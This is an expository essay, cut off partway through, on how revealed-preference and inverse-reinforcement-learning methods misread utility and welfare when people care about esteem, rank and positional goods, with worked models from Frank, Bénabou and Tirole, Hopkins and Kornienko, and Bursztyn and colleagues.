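# Inferring Utility from Choices Made for Esteem and Status

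## What does it mean to infer utility from choices, and what is special about esteem?

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from their choices among available options. Economists use it to estimate demand, forecast how buyers will respond to a tax and judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Machine-learning researchers have developed related methods to infer what a driver or a robot's teacher wants from their actions. Both fields produce a utility function (often called a reward function in machine learning), which gives each option a number that is higher the more the person prefers it. A preference learner is any procedure that fits such a function to observed choices.

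People choose partly to be admired, to rank above others or to think well of themselves. They want esteem, the good opinion of others, both for its own sake and for what it brings. *Social Image and Economic Behavior in the Field* (Bursztyn and Jensen, 2017) reviews field experiments in which concern for others' opinions strongly affected a range of behaviour. Where such motives are at work, an option's worth varies with who is watching and what everyone else has. Most preference learners assume that it depends only on the chooser and the option, and a utility function inferred without the social information can mislead.

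### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a packet of biscuits costs $1 and a box of chocolates $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two packets and four boxes. Four packets and two boxes would have cost only $8. The shopper could have bought that cheaper bundle but didn't, so we infer a preference for the chosen one. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on four packets and two boxes. Last week's bundle would now have cost $8, so we infer the opposite preference. No fixed utility function in which more is better can account for both purchases.

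In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed an axiom that rules out reversals of this kind between two bundles. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea in 1950 to chains of purchases, where A ranks above B and B above C, and in 1982 Hal Varian gave the version now standard, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which also allows for ties (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*). Under Varian's axiom, if a chain of purchases ranks bundle A at least as high as bundle B, then A must not have been strictly cheaper than B on the day the person bought B.

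Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when the person could have been maximizing some utility function within the budget. To check whether such a function exists, the analyst looks for two numbers for each purchase, a level of utility and a value for one more dollar, that together satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A standard computer routine either finds such numbers or establishes that none exist. If any utility function fits, so does one that is continuous and rises in every good, with extra units adding no more than earlier ones did. Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that no finite number of observations could therefore show that a person's real utility lacked these properties.

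The utility an analyst recovers from choices is fairly imprecise. Only the order of the utility numbers is meaningful, so any transformation that keeps the order fits the choices equally well. Krishnamurthy therefore estimates a set of utility functions and considers a single best estimate useless. Crawford and De Rock show how to use the same data to bound which bundles a person ranks as equal. These bounds can be far apart when there are few purchases, and they tighten as purchases at new prices are added. According to *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), Samuelson already understood the core of this identification problem, which is whether the available data could, in principle, single out one explanation from its rivals.

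Afriat's record contains only prices and one person's quantities. Suppose the shopper had guests to impress in the first week and none in the second. The shopper may have a stable preference for chocolates in company and biscuits when alone, but the choices would look contradictory in the record. If guests had come every week, the purchases might have passed the test, and the fitted function would have assigned the chocolates a value that came from the company.

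### Noisy choices and sequences of actions

Real people facing the same options choose differently, and one person wavers from day to day. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual repair, which goes back to work by Daniel McFadden in 1973. The utility of an option has a systematic part and a random part, and the chooser knows the random part while the analyst does not. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme-value distribution) independently across options, the probability of choosing option c takes a simple form:

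P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / [the sum of exp(β·U) over all the options]

Economists call this the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. A preference learner uses the same formula to infer utilities from choices. The logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap in utility, so a learner that assumes β = 1 and sees a 73–27 split infers a gap of 1. It can infer only gaps, because adding the same amount to every option's utility changes no probability.

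In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that the rule, or something close to it, underlies much of the machine learning that fits rewards to human behaviour, including the training of AI systems on people's comparisons of answers. They also object that the rule allows only for noise, when people depart from the best choice systematically. Esteem raises a similar difficulty, although wanting it is not a mistake. If 0.4 of the gap of 1 comes from the option itself and 0.6 from being seen to choose it, the person still splits 73–27 in company but would split about 60–40 alone. Observing more choices made in company would make the estimate of the 73% more precise, but it would not show how much of the gap comes from esteem.

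Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, extends the method from single choices to sequences of actions. Each action brings an immediate reward and changes which situations are likely to come next. A driver may turn into a side street because it is pleasant or because it leads to a faster bridge, so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. That total replaces U in the formula. The algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes the observed sequence most probable. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

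### Predicting choices and judging who is better off

An inferred utility function has two different uses, predicting what people will do and judging whether they gain or lose. *Social welfare and profit maximization from revealed preferences* (2017) makes a related distinction within computer science, between research that learns buyers' valuations for prediction and research that looks for the prices with the highest social welfare or profit.

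Predictions and claims about welfare often appear together. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market in which a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would raise total revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and improve the welfare of most citizens. One could check the predictions about revenue and emissions after the reform, but not the claim about welfare, which holds only if the fitted function measures what is good for the people concerned. Welfare economics has always needed functions of this kind. In *Empirical Welfare Economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2021) rework several of the field's classical questions for an analyst who has only records of past choices. For instance, they ask whether an allocation could be efficient under some utilities that fit those records.

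A function can predict choices well and still fail as a measure of welfare. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward is defined as the logarithm of each observed choice probability. This function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from the reward the person was pursuing. Many other functions fit just as well but make different predictions once the environment changes, so even the predictions are reliable only under the old conditions.

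Concern for what others have produces one version of this failure. Suppose a man's satisfaction is u − g, where u depends on his own car and g depends on the size of his neighbour's car. He has no control over his neighbour's car, so g is the same whatever he buys and doesn't affect his choices. A learner that recovers only u can therefore predict every purchase he makes. But if he and his neighbour both trade up to larger cars, the learner will record a gain for each of them, even if g rises by more than u.

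Frank (1996), in *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services*, applied the point to health insurance. He compared a free basic plan, which families give up if they want anything better, with a voucher that they can top up. More families buy elaborate coverage under the voucher. On the conventional view this is no cause for concern, since they pay the full cost of the extra coverage. But if satisfaction also depends on how one's care compares with other people's, their purchases make everyone who stays on the basic plan less satisfied. The same choices therefore lead to different conclusions under the two views. Frank added that this loss of satisfaction does not require envy, because people judge what is adequate by what they see around them.

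### Rank, the opinion of others and self-image

Everyday talk of "status" runs together three motives that respond to different things.

People who want rank want to have more than others, whether or not anyone else knows. An employee who was content with her salary may change jobs after seeing a list of her colleagues' higher salaries, even though her own pay is the same and only her perceived rank has fallen.

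Esteem depends on what other people believe. A man who pays extra for a premium credard, and lays it on the table when the bill comes, gets little from the card if nobody looks. The part of his utility that depends on others' beliefs about him is his image utility. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) use a hypothetical choice to separate image utility from rank. Average income among your peers is $200,000. You can earn $100,000 and have everyone know it, or earn $90,000 while everyone believes that you earn $120,000. Anyone who chooses the lower income gives up $10,000 and some real standing to look richer.

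Self-image is what people believe about themselves, and it can motivate choices that nobody else sees. Someone might put a banknote into a charity box in an empty hallway and walk on feeling more generous. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, explain that people are uncertain of their own traits and infer them partly from their own conduct, so the gift gives the donor evidence of their own generosity. A favourable self-image is pleasant, and it can also be useful because confidence sustains effort and makes it easier to convince others.

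The term "self-image" can mislead because it is used in different senses. Bottan and colleagues use it for the satisfaction of knowing that one is richer than others, which is a desire for rank. In Bénabou and Henkel's sense, it covers beliefs about one's honesty, competence or discipline, which need not involve comparison with anyone. The difference matters for inference because hiding a choice from everyone removes only the immediate chance to impress. The person still has more or less than others, so the desire for rank can still affect the choice, as can self-image in Bénabou and Henkel's sense.

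### Hirsch's positional goods

Other people's possessions can matter even to someone who doesn't care about being admired. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), and Frank illustrates the idea with a house that has a commanding view. Everyone wants the view, but only one home in ten has it, so those homes go to the wealthiest tenth of families. If all incomes doubled, the same families would still get them, probably at a higher price. *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of Hirsch's book, concludes that growth cannot satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

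Hirsch never precisely defined "positional good", and later writers use the term differently. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply: Old Master paintings, suburban land, unspoilt tourist destinations, leadership jobs. When more people want such a good, it becomes crowded, its price rises, or the requirements for getting it increase, as when a job that once required a school certificate comes to require a degree. Most economists now follow Frank and mean a good whose value to its owner depends strongly on how it compares with what others have. A house with a view fits Hirsch's idea even if its owner never thinks about the neighbours, but it fits Frank's only to the extent that the owner enjoys the view more because the neighbours don't have one.

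Positional goods also differ from status goods, which people buy partly because owning them shows wealth, taste or rank. A good school gives a child an advantage over other applicants even if the parents tell nobody where the child goes. In Tyssedal's example, a pair of headphones sounds worse once its owner has tried a better pair, because of the comparison and not because of what other people think.

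### What the usual data leave out

In the standard theory, utility depends only on the option itself. When people care about rank and esteem, it depends on at least three things: the option, what other people have, and what other people believe about the chooser. A till receipt or click log records the option. It seldom records the choice's visibility, meaning the degree to which others could observe the choice and who made it, and it almost never records what they concluded about the chooser. Their conclusions also depend on what everyone else buys, since an expensive watch is evidence of wealth only as long as poorer people do not wear one. Economists have built formal models of status around that dependence.

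Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly complain that designers of AI systems built to match human preferences tend to assume those preferences are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". In economics, *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues that credible inference from observed choices has limited feasibility even when people care only about their own consumption and leisure, and is harder still when they have preferences about how things are distributed. It proposes asking people what they would choose in hypothetical situations, which can include situations that do not arise in ordinary life. One example is a choice between earning $100,000 and merely seeming to earn $120,000. No market offers this choice, and it specifies what other people believe, which a record of purchases would omit.

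## How do economists write status and esteem into a utility function?

Economists disagree about what to add to the standard utility function to account for status. Some add what other people consume. Others add what observers conclude about the person, or let utility depend on beliefs of any kind. If a learner records only the purchase, which of its conclusions are wrong depends on which of these approaches is used.

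### Comparison with the average

Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that concern for status drives much of what people buy, and in 1949 James Duesenberry built a theory of saving on the same idea. *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics* (McCormick, 2018) describes the puzzle in American data that he wanted to solve. In any one year, rich families saved a larger share of their income than poor families did, but the share of national income saved did not rise as the country grew richer between 1869 and 1929. Duesenberry argued that families feel pressure to spend whenever they see better goods than their own, which he called the demonstration effect. Rich families see such goods much less often than poor families do, so they save a larger share of their income. If all incomes double, everyone still sees better goods as often as before, so saving rates don't change.

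Later economists put the comparison into the utility function itself. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, give the two usual forms. If x is a person's own income and X is the average in society, the additive form is

v = x − δ·X

and the ratio form is

v = x^(1−γ) · (x/X)^γ

When δ or γ is 0, only the person's own income matters, and when it is 1, only the comparison with others matters. Both parameters measure the degree of positionality, which is the share of the value of an extra unit of income or consumption that comes from having more relative to others. We can rewrite the additive form as (1 − δ)·x + δ·(x − X). One more dollar adds 1 − δ through the first term and δ through the person's lead over the average, so the comparison accounts for a share δ of the total.

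Economists can estimate δ from a choice between two societies. Suppose you earn $2,500 a month in one, where the average is $3,000, and $2,040 in the other, where the average is $2,000. Someone who finds them equally good would give up $460 of income to have the average fall by $1,000, so δ is 0.46 (the ratio form gives 0.5). Among the Costa Rican students whom Alpizar and colleagues surveyed, the average δ for income was 0.40 or 0.45, depending on the form.

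The degree also varies between goods. We know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy, and Frank built a formal model on that difference in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985). Alpizar and colleagues show that the degree for income is the average of the degrees for the separate goods, weighted by the share of income spent on each. If a family spends half its income on housing with a degree of 0.6 and half on insurance with a degree of 0.2, the degree for its income is 0.4.

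In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank argues that the losses arise because comparison with others matters more for some goods than for others. He compares the result to an arms race, in which two rival countries each arm because falling behind is dangerous, and both spend more without becoming safer. The race happens only because being behind in weapons matters more than being behind in domestic consumption. If both mattered equally, the wish for more weapons than the rival would exactly offset the wish to keep up in consumption. Frank concludes that people buy too much housing, where comparison matters a lot, and take too little leisure, where it matters less.

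### A worked example: how long to work

Suppose everyone is alike and earns a wage of 1. A person works a share h of the day, consumes c = h and has 1 − h left as leisure. Utility is

U = ln(c − g·C) + ln(1 − h)

where C is average consumption and g is the degree of positionality of consumption. Leisure here is not positional at all, an assumption that economists have often made in work on income tax.

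Each person takes C as given, since one worker's effect on the average is negligible. Working a little longer raises the first term at the rate 1/(h − g·C) and lowers the second at the rate 1/(1 − h). The person stops where the two rates are equal, which means that h − g·C = 1 − h. As everyone is alike, everyone chooses the same h, and average consumption C equals h too. Substituting gives (1 − g)·h = 1 − h, so

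h = 1/(2 − g)

Without any comparison (g = 0), people work half the day. With g = 0.5 they work two-thirds of it.

Now suppose they could agree on a common working day. Average consumption C would then equal h, so c − g·C would equal (1 − g)·h. The logarithm of this is ln(h) plus a constant, so the best common choice maximizes ln(h) + ln(1 − h), which gives h = 1/2 for any value of g.

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, we can rank the outcomes by (c − g·C)·(1 − h). With g = 0.5, this product is 1/9 when everyone works two-thirds of the day and 1/8 when everyone works half, so everyone would gain from the shorter day. But anyone who cut back to half a day alone would get only 1/12. Economists call the loss each person's consumption causes others by lowering their relative standing a positional externality. The example also agrees with Frank's condition. If leisure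 were as positional as consumption, 1 − g would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel, and people would choose to work half the day of their own accord.

A learner that sees the hours and the pay but leaves C out of its utility function fits b·ln(c) + ln(1 − h). A person with that utility would work until b/h = 1/(1 − h), so from h = 2/3 the learner infers b = 2, and people appear to give consumption twice the weight of leisure. That weight is correct for a small change in one person's pay with everyone else's held fixed, but for a change made by everyone the true weight is 1, since the joint problem was to maximize ln(h) + ln(1 − h).

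The fitted function still gets much right. If all wages double, it correctly predicts that people will keep working two-thirds of the day. If the government then takes half of all earnings and returns the money in equal shares, the function correctly predicts that people will cut back to half the day. The predictions hold because, whenever everyone consumes the same amount, one more unit of consumption is worth 1/(c − 0.5·c), which equals 2/c.

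The fitted utility function's predictions fail when one person's circumstances change and other people's do not. If a single worker's wage doubles while average consumption stays at 2/3, the true utility function implies that she will work 7/12 of the day, but the fitted one still implies 2/3. The same gap appears if her wage stays at 1 and she moves somewhere with average consumption of only 1/3.

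A learner can predict perfectly how people will respond to the tax and still misjudge its effect on their welfare. Under the tax, everyone goes from working two-thirds of the day to working half of it, which raises true well-being from 1/9 to 1/8 on the scale above. But the fitted function, c²·(1 − h), falls from about 0.148 to 0.125, so the learner would conclude that the tax made everyone worse off.

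Observing more people in more situations would expose this error under the additive form, but not necessarily under the ratio form. With the ratio form inside the logarithm, utility is ln(c) − g·ln(C) + ln(1 − h). Other people's consumption then doesn't affect anyone's choices, as with the neighbour's car in the earlier example. Everyone works half the day, although with g = 0.5 they would all be better off working a third of it. The learner infers b = 1, but the true weight is 0.5 when everyone's consumption changes together. Its predictions are right even when only one person's wage changes, so the mistake can't be detected from any record of hours and wages. The ratio form explained people's answers better than the additive form in the only test Alpizar and colleagues knew of, but the researchers who ran it thought the question needed more work.

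### Rank

An average can hide a lot. Someone just above it may have overtaken half the population or only a few people. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, instead define status as a person's rank in the distribution of spending on one positional good. Utility then has the general form

U(x, y, F(x))

where x is spending on the positional good, y is everything else and F(x) is the share of people who spend less than x on it. How far ahead you are of the people below you doesn't matter, only how many of them there are.

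In equilibrium each person spends more than is efficient on the positional good, as in the working-hours example. The model also implies that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on display, and that utility is lower at each level of income because a person whose income has not changed has more people above them. In a more equal society, the model implies that the poor are worse off. This is probably because when incomes are close together, spending slightly more moves a person past many others, so everyone has more to gain by spending.

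The second result depends on whom one compares. In *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, Hopkins and Kornienko later compared people who hold the same rank in two societies, rather than people with the same income. By this comparison, raising the lowest incomes does help the poorest. But the poorest then compete more with those above them, and people in the middle can end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen.

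Veblen and Duesenberry disagreed about whether equal incomes would ease the pressure to spend. Duesenberry imagined a tax that left every family with $5,000 a year. He thought that once people had adjusted, nobody would see better goods than their own, so they would feel less pressure to spend and would save more. Veblen believed that people want to outdo each other, not merely keep up, so the competition would continue. McCormick considers this an open empirical question. The usual formulas imply Veblen's result, perhaps unintentionally. In the working-hours example, everyone consumes the same amount and still works too long. Getting Duesenberry's result would require a function in which falling behind others lowers utility but getting ahead of them does not raise it.

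Why people dislike a gap also matters. Hopkins's *Cardinal Sins?* compares rivals with people who are averse to inequality. Both groups overspend or misspend when each person chooses separately. The best plan for everyone's consumption would make all the rivals better off, but among people who dislike inequality it would make the rich worse off. A learner that knew only that people respond to each other's consumption could not tell whether the rich would gain or lose from such a plan.

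### What observers infer

Unlike the models so far, signalling models require an audience. In Bernheim's (1994) model, status depends on what other people believe about a person's inner dispositions. Others can't see these dispositions directly, so they infer them from what the person does.

Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, work through a special case with numbers. Each worker has a preferred working day of t hours, and these preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The worker chooses h hours, and observers who see h form a belief b about t. The payoff is

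−(h − t)² − E·(10 − b)²

The first part is the utility the worker loses by departing from their own preference. The second part is esteem from observers, who most admire someone who likes to work ten hours. They think people who prefer fewer hours are lazy and people who prefer more are neglecting their families. E is the weight the worker puts on esteem.

When E is 0.25, each type of worker chooses a different number of hours. A man who would like to work five hours works six and a half. Observers know that people work longer than they would like, so they correctly infer that he prefers five. But if he worked only five, they would think he was lazier than he is.

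When E is 1.25, everyone who prefers two hours or more works exactly 10.5, so observers can infer only that such a worker's preference lies between 2 and 20. The average of (10 − t)² over that range is 28, while a worker known to prefer two hours would face a penalty of 64. He therefore works 8.5 hours more than he would like. Someone who worked slightly less than 10.5 hours would no longer be grouped with the others, and his esteem would drop sharply even though the formula for esteem is smooth. The norm also differs from the ten hours that people most admire. Other norms could sustain themselves in the same way, and Patel and Cartwright accept that this makes the model hard to use for prediction.

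They also ask what happens if some observers are naive and assume that people who work nine hours simply like working nine hours. A small departure from the norm then lowers the worker's image utility only slightly, and norms become harder to sustain. Image utility therefore depends on how observers reason as well as what they see.

Purchases can signal wealth in a similar way. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Hodrick and Bernheim, 1996) describes a market in which budget brands sell at cost, while luxury brands of no higher quality sell for more to people who want to advertise their wealth. This can happen, but ordinarily only if people's willingness to trade other things for the visible good does not change steadily with wealth (a failure of the "single-crossing property").

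The most widely applicable version of the signalling approach comes from Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, who study good deeds such as giving blood. Utility is

U = (v + m·y)·a − K(a) + x·[p·E(v | a, y) − q·E(m | a, y)]

Here a is how much of an activity a person does, v is how much they value doing it for its own sake, m is how much they value money, y is the payment for each unit, and K(a) is the effort it takes. Image utility is the part in square brackets multiplied by visibility x. E(v | a, y) is the observers' best estimate of v once they know a and y, and E(m | a, y) is the same for m. The weights p and q measure how much the person wants to appear generous and not to appear greedy, respectively.

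Payment therefore makes the act more worthwhile, but it also makes observers wonder whether the donor came for the money. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women agreed. With a payment of about $7, only 30 percent did. When the women could pass the money on to a charity, 53 percent agreed. Men's willingness changed little. A utility function with only v, m and the effort would imply that the payment could not reduce donations.

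The same formula covers self-image, because people remember what they did for longer than they remember why. If x is the chance that a person will forget their motives, then E(v | a, y) becomes their own later estimate of how generous they are.

### Why the esteem an act earns depends on who else does it

Observers judge donors against people who don't donate, so the esteem for a gift depends on how common giving is. Suppose that generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and that the most generous people are the ones who give. If a tenth of the population gives, donors average 0.95 and everyone else averages 0.45, so giving brings much honour while not giving brings almost no shame. If nine-tenths give, donors average 0.55 and the rest average 0.05, so nearly all the pressure to give comes from shame. The difference between the two groups happens to be 0.5 in both cases.

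The difference in esteem between people who give and people who don't can change with the share who give. Bénabou and Tirole also consider a population in which most people are fairly generous and a few are not. With the particular distribution they use, the difference is about 0.34 when a tenth of people give and 0.51 when nine-tenths do, so each new donor makes it more embarrassing not to give. If people care enough about their image, there are two stable outcomes, one in which everybody gives and one in which nobody does. Two towns with identical inhabitants could settle on different outcomes, and a learner that saw only the donations would conclude that one town was far more generous.

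The pattern reverses when most people are ordinary and very few are saintly. Honour is then the main motive, and it fades as more people act, so each additional person who acts gives others less reason to do the same. Bénabou and Tirole expect this for acts such as donating an organ. They expect shame to dominate for crime, because most people already obey the law and a clean record earns little admiration.

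Esteem of this kind is partly a contest, like positional consumption. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, write image utility as

x·S(observers' estimate of the person − a reference point)

where x is again visibility and the reference point is an average of the observers' estimates of everybody, possibly with more weight on some people than on others. If observers learn nothing, they see everyone as average and image utility is zero. If S is a straight line and everyone has equal weight, one person's pride exactly offsets another's shame, because accurate observers cannot think that everyone is above average. The total is negative when shame grows faster than pride and the reference point leans towards the best performers, and positive when both are the other way round.

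### Wanting esteem without seeming to

In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit point out that people who visibly seek esteem get less of it. A donor who calls a press conference may have given more than an anonymous one, but observers suspect that he gave for the publicity, so he can't buy their esteem as he would buy a car.

In signalling models, an onlooker can't tell a generous donor from a vain one because people differ in how much they care about appearances. If everyone cared equally, observers could allow for it. Bénabou and Tirole find that greater visibility raises the reward for giving but makes observers more suspicious of the motive. Once visibility is high, the extra giving that publicity brings grows only with the cube root of visibility, so making gifts eight times as visible would double the effect. They add that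 anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of donations, even though people widely consider them the most admirable.

People may hide the motive from themselves as well. Bénabou and Tirole describe an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, who ranked environmental performance near the top of what mattered to them in a car and social status near the bottom. When asked what their neighbours or average compatriots cared about, they reversed the ranking. So economists can't simply ask people how much they want esteem and put the answer into the utility function.

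### Payoffs that contain beliefs

Esteem is one of many cases in which people care about beliefs directly. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed a general framework for such cases, which they called psychological games. Unlike in an ordinary game, a player's payoff may depend on what players believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, as well as on the moves they make. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given these beliefs, and the beliefs match what the players do.

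Suppose a passenger feels guilty about disappointing a taxi driver. If she tips s when she thinks he expects e, her payoff is −s − 1.5·(e − s) for any tip up to e, and −s for any larger tip. Each dollar she withholds from the expected tip saves her $1 but adds guilt equivalent to losing $1.50, so she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. If she knows what he expects, she tips $5 when he expects $5 and nothing when he expects nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria under the same utility function.

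In the 1989 framework, only players' initial beliefs can enter their payoffs. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg later let payoffs also depend on beliefs that change during play and on other players' beliefs. Modeling esteem requires this extension because a donor cares what others think of them after seeing the gift.

A lecturer at the 2016 Russell Sage Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics introduced belief-based utility as a departure from functions that depend only on physical outcomes. This approach is so general that some belief-dependent payoff fits almost any behaviour. If the passenger tips $5, she may be generous, she may feel guilty, or she may want the driver to think well of her. To test the guilt explanation, a learner would need to know what she thought the driver expected. Relative-consumption and signalling models limit much more tightly which beliefs or comparisons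 matter, so evidence can contradict them more easily.

### Do people want status for itself or for what it brings?

None of these formulas explains why people care about rank or esteem. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, asks whether the concern is direct or instrumental. A job applicant wants the interviewer to think she is talented because that affects whether she gets the job. She may or may not also care about the interviewer's opinion for its own sake.

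The best argument for a direct concern for status is evolutionary. Among many animals, high rank brings better access to food and mates. Frank adds that in early human famines there was always some food, and it went to those who had more than others. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who wanted to be ahead, just as it favoured people who liked sweet food when food was scarce. The desire could persist even where it no longer helps. Postlewaite finds this argument compelling but doubts that evolution could have given anyone a wish for advanced degrees or fashionable clothes. If we have an inborn respect for intelligence, degrees will bring status only in societies where clever people tend to get them.

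He objects to putting rank into the utility function mainly because an economist who may add any motive to the function can explain any behaviour after the fact, and a theory that no behaviour could contradict predicts nothing. He prefers to assume that people want ordinary goods for themselves and their children, and then to work out when this would lead them to act as if they cared about rank.

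Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, point out that markets do not allocate everything people want. Their examples include a respectful audience, a good seat in church and a spouse. In their model, women differ in a quality that all men value, and the men who inherit the most marry the women with the most of it. Parents who care about their sons therefore have a reason to save beyond what the money itself will buy.

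In a simple two-period version, all the fathers start with equal wealth. The father whose son will make the least desirable match saves only what he would have saved anyway. The better the son's match, the more his father saves. In equilibrium, the sacrifice of saving more exactly cancels the benefit of the better match, so the fathers end up equally well off, though their sons are unequally rich. An outsider would think the fathers cared about their place in the distribution of wealth, although their underlying preferences don't include it.

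Another society could contain the same people with the same tastes but follow an aristocratic rule. Men inherit their rank, and high-ranking men marry the wealthiest women whether or not the men are rich. A family that breaks the rule loses its rank, which can be enough to make everyone follow it. Since saving doesn't improve a son's rank, people save less. Cole and colleagues note that it is tempting to explain Japan's high savings and the United States' low savings by saying that the Japanese are more patient. A learner that fitted a rate of patience to each of the two imaginary societies would make the same mistake, inferring a difference in patience between people whose tastes are identical.

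The two positions are closer than they look. Frank, who makes the evolutionary case, also argues that many important rewards depend on relative spending. A family that spends less on housing than the rest of its community may have to send its children to a worse school. Postlewaite agrees that some concern for rank is probably inborn, but he disagrees with Frank about scarce houses and similar goods. He argues that with a complete set of markets, competition for these goods affects other people only through prices, and the outcome is efficient. Inefficiency arises when people compete through their spending for something that has no price, such as a marriage partner. Frank's argument holds only if people compete in this way or directly dislike being behind.

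A taste for status could also come from upbringing, rather than from genes or from the benefits status brings. Bisin and Verdier (1998) model how cultures pass on preferences, and ask when a concern for status would survive in the long run. On this view, people really do value status, but their grandchildren may value it more or less than they do.

The two explanations differ in what would change g, the number the learner has estimated. Suppose that g in the working-hours example is 0.5 because places at good schools go to the families who spend most on housing. A shorter working day for everyone would still be an improvement, since the same number of children would get in. But if the city allocated places by lottery, families would lose this reason to outspend their neighbours. The true g would fall to zero, people would go home earlier without any tax, and predictions based on 0.5 would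 be wrong. If g came from a direct wish to be ahead, the lottery would not change it. The welfare calculation would also have to include the pleasure of being ahead and the pain of being behind, whereas on the instrumental view it would include only the schooling.

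## What errors follow when a price paid is read as a gain in welfare?

Someone who pays $100 for a watch presumably expects to be better off with it than without it. Economists add up such gains to estimate how much a product benefits its customers. When people compare themselves with others, this total is too high for goods that bring status, because people buy them partly to escape a loss that other buyers have caused. It is too low for goods that bring little status, such as safety at work or free time, because someone who buys more of them when others do not falls behind on the goods that people do compare.

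### Being the only one without a watch

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of what a person gains from a product. Let u(1, X) be the person's utility, in dollars, from having the product when a share X of other people have it, and let u(0, X) be their utility, also in dollars, from going without it. Let p be the price. We can set u(0, 0), the person's utility when nobody has the product, to zero.

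Individual consumer surplus (ICS) is what the person gains when everyone else's consumption stays as it is. For a buyer,

ICS = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

Product market surplus (PMS) is what the person gains compared with a world in which nobody has the product:

PMS = u(1, X) − p

Subtracting one from the other gives

ICS = PMS − u(0, X)

The equation also holds for people who don't buy. Their ICS is zero and their PMS is u(0, X), because the product affects them only by changing what it is like not to have it.

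Market data and most surveys measure ICS, which equals PMS if other people's purchases don't affect those who go without. Bursztyn and colleagues note that most earlier research on products like social media assumed they don't. If going without becomes unpleasant as a product spreads, u(0, X) is negative and ICS is higher than PMS. ICS can also be lower than PMS, as with mosquito nets, because a family without one benefits when its neighbours' nets reduce the spread of malaria.

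Suppose a watch costs 100 and gives its owner 60 of enjoyment, plus 50 of prestige if nobody else has one. A person without a watch loses nothing if nobody has one, but loses 80 if everyone else does. The first buyer gains 60 + 50 − 100 = 10, so people start buying. Once everyone has a watch, the prestige is gone and each owner is left with 60 − 100 = −40. Anyone who went without would be at −80, so the standard measure shows a gain of 40 for every buyer, although each is 40 worse off than if the watch had never existed.

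If prestige fades and the harm of going without grows in proportion to X, then at any level of ownership an owner gets 10 − 50X and a non-owner gets −80X. Buying is better by 10 + 30X, which is positive whatever other people do. The buyers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen differently. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap when someone buys a product (ICS is positive) but would be better off if nobody had it (PMS is negative). Here, owners are worse off than in a world without watches once more than a fifth of people have one.

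Testing different prices wouldn't reveal the problem. If the seller raised the price for one customer while everyone else kept their watches, that customer would pay up to 140. An analyst would conclude that the watch was worth 140 and that buyers who paid 100 gained 40. Choices depend only on the difference between u(1, X) and u(0, X), so an analyst can't tell from them whether the product has raised the first or lowered the second.

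Product market surplus leaves out the seller's profit. If a watch sells for 100 and costs 100 to make, the seller earns nothing, so the buyer's loss of 40 is also society's loss. If the watch costs only 20 to make, as a luxury brand's might in Hodrick and Bernheim's model, the seller earns 80. The buyer still loses 40, but buyer and seller together gain 40.

### Paying students to leave TikTok

To measure product market surplus, researchers have to ask people about an outcome that no single buyer can choose. Bursztyn and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023 with American college students recruited through a survey company.

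The students first stated the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. This amount measures ICS. A computer would then draw a random offer. If the offer was above a selected student's minimum, the researchers would pay the offer, not the minimum. Overstating the minimum therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could make the student miss an offer worth accepting.

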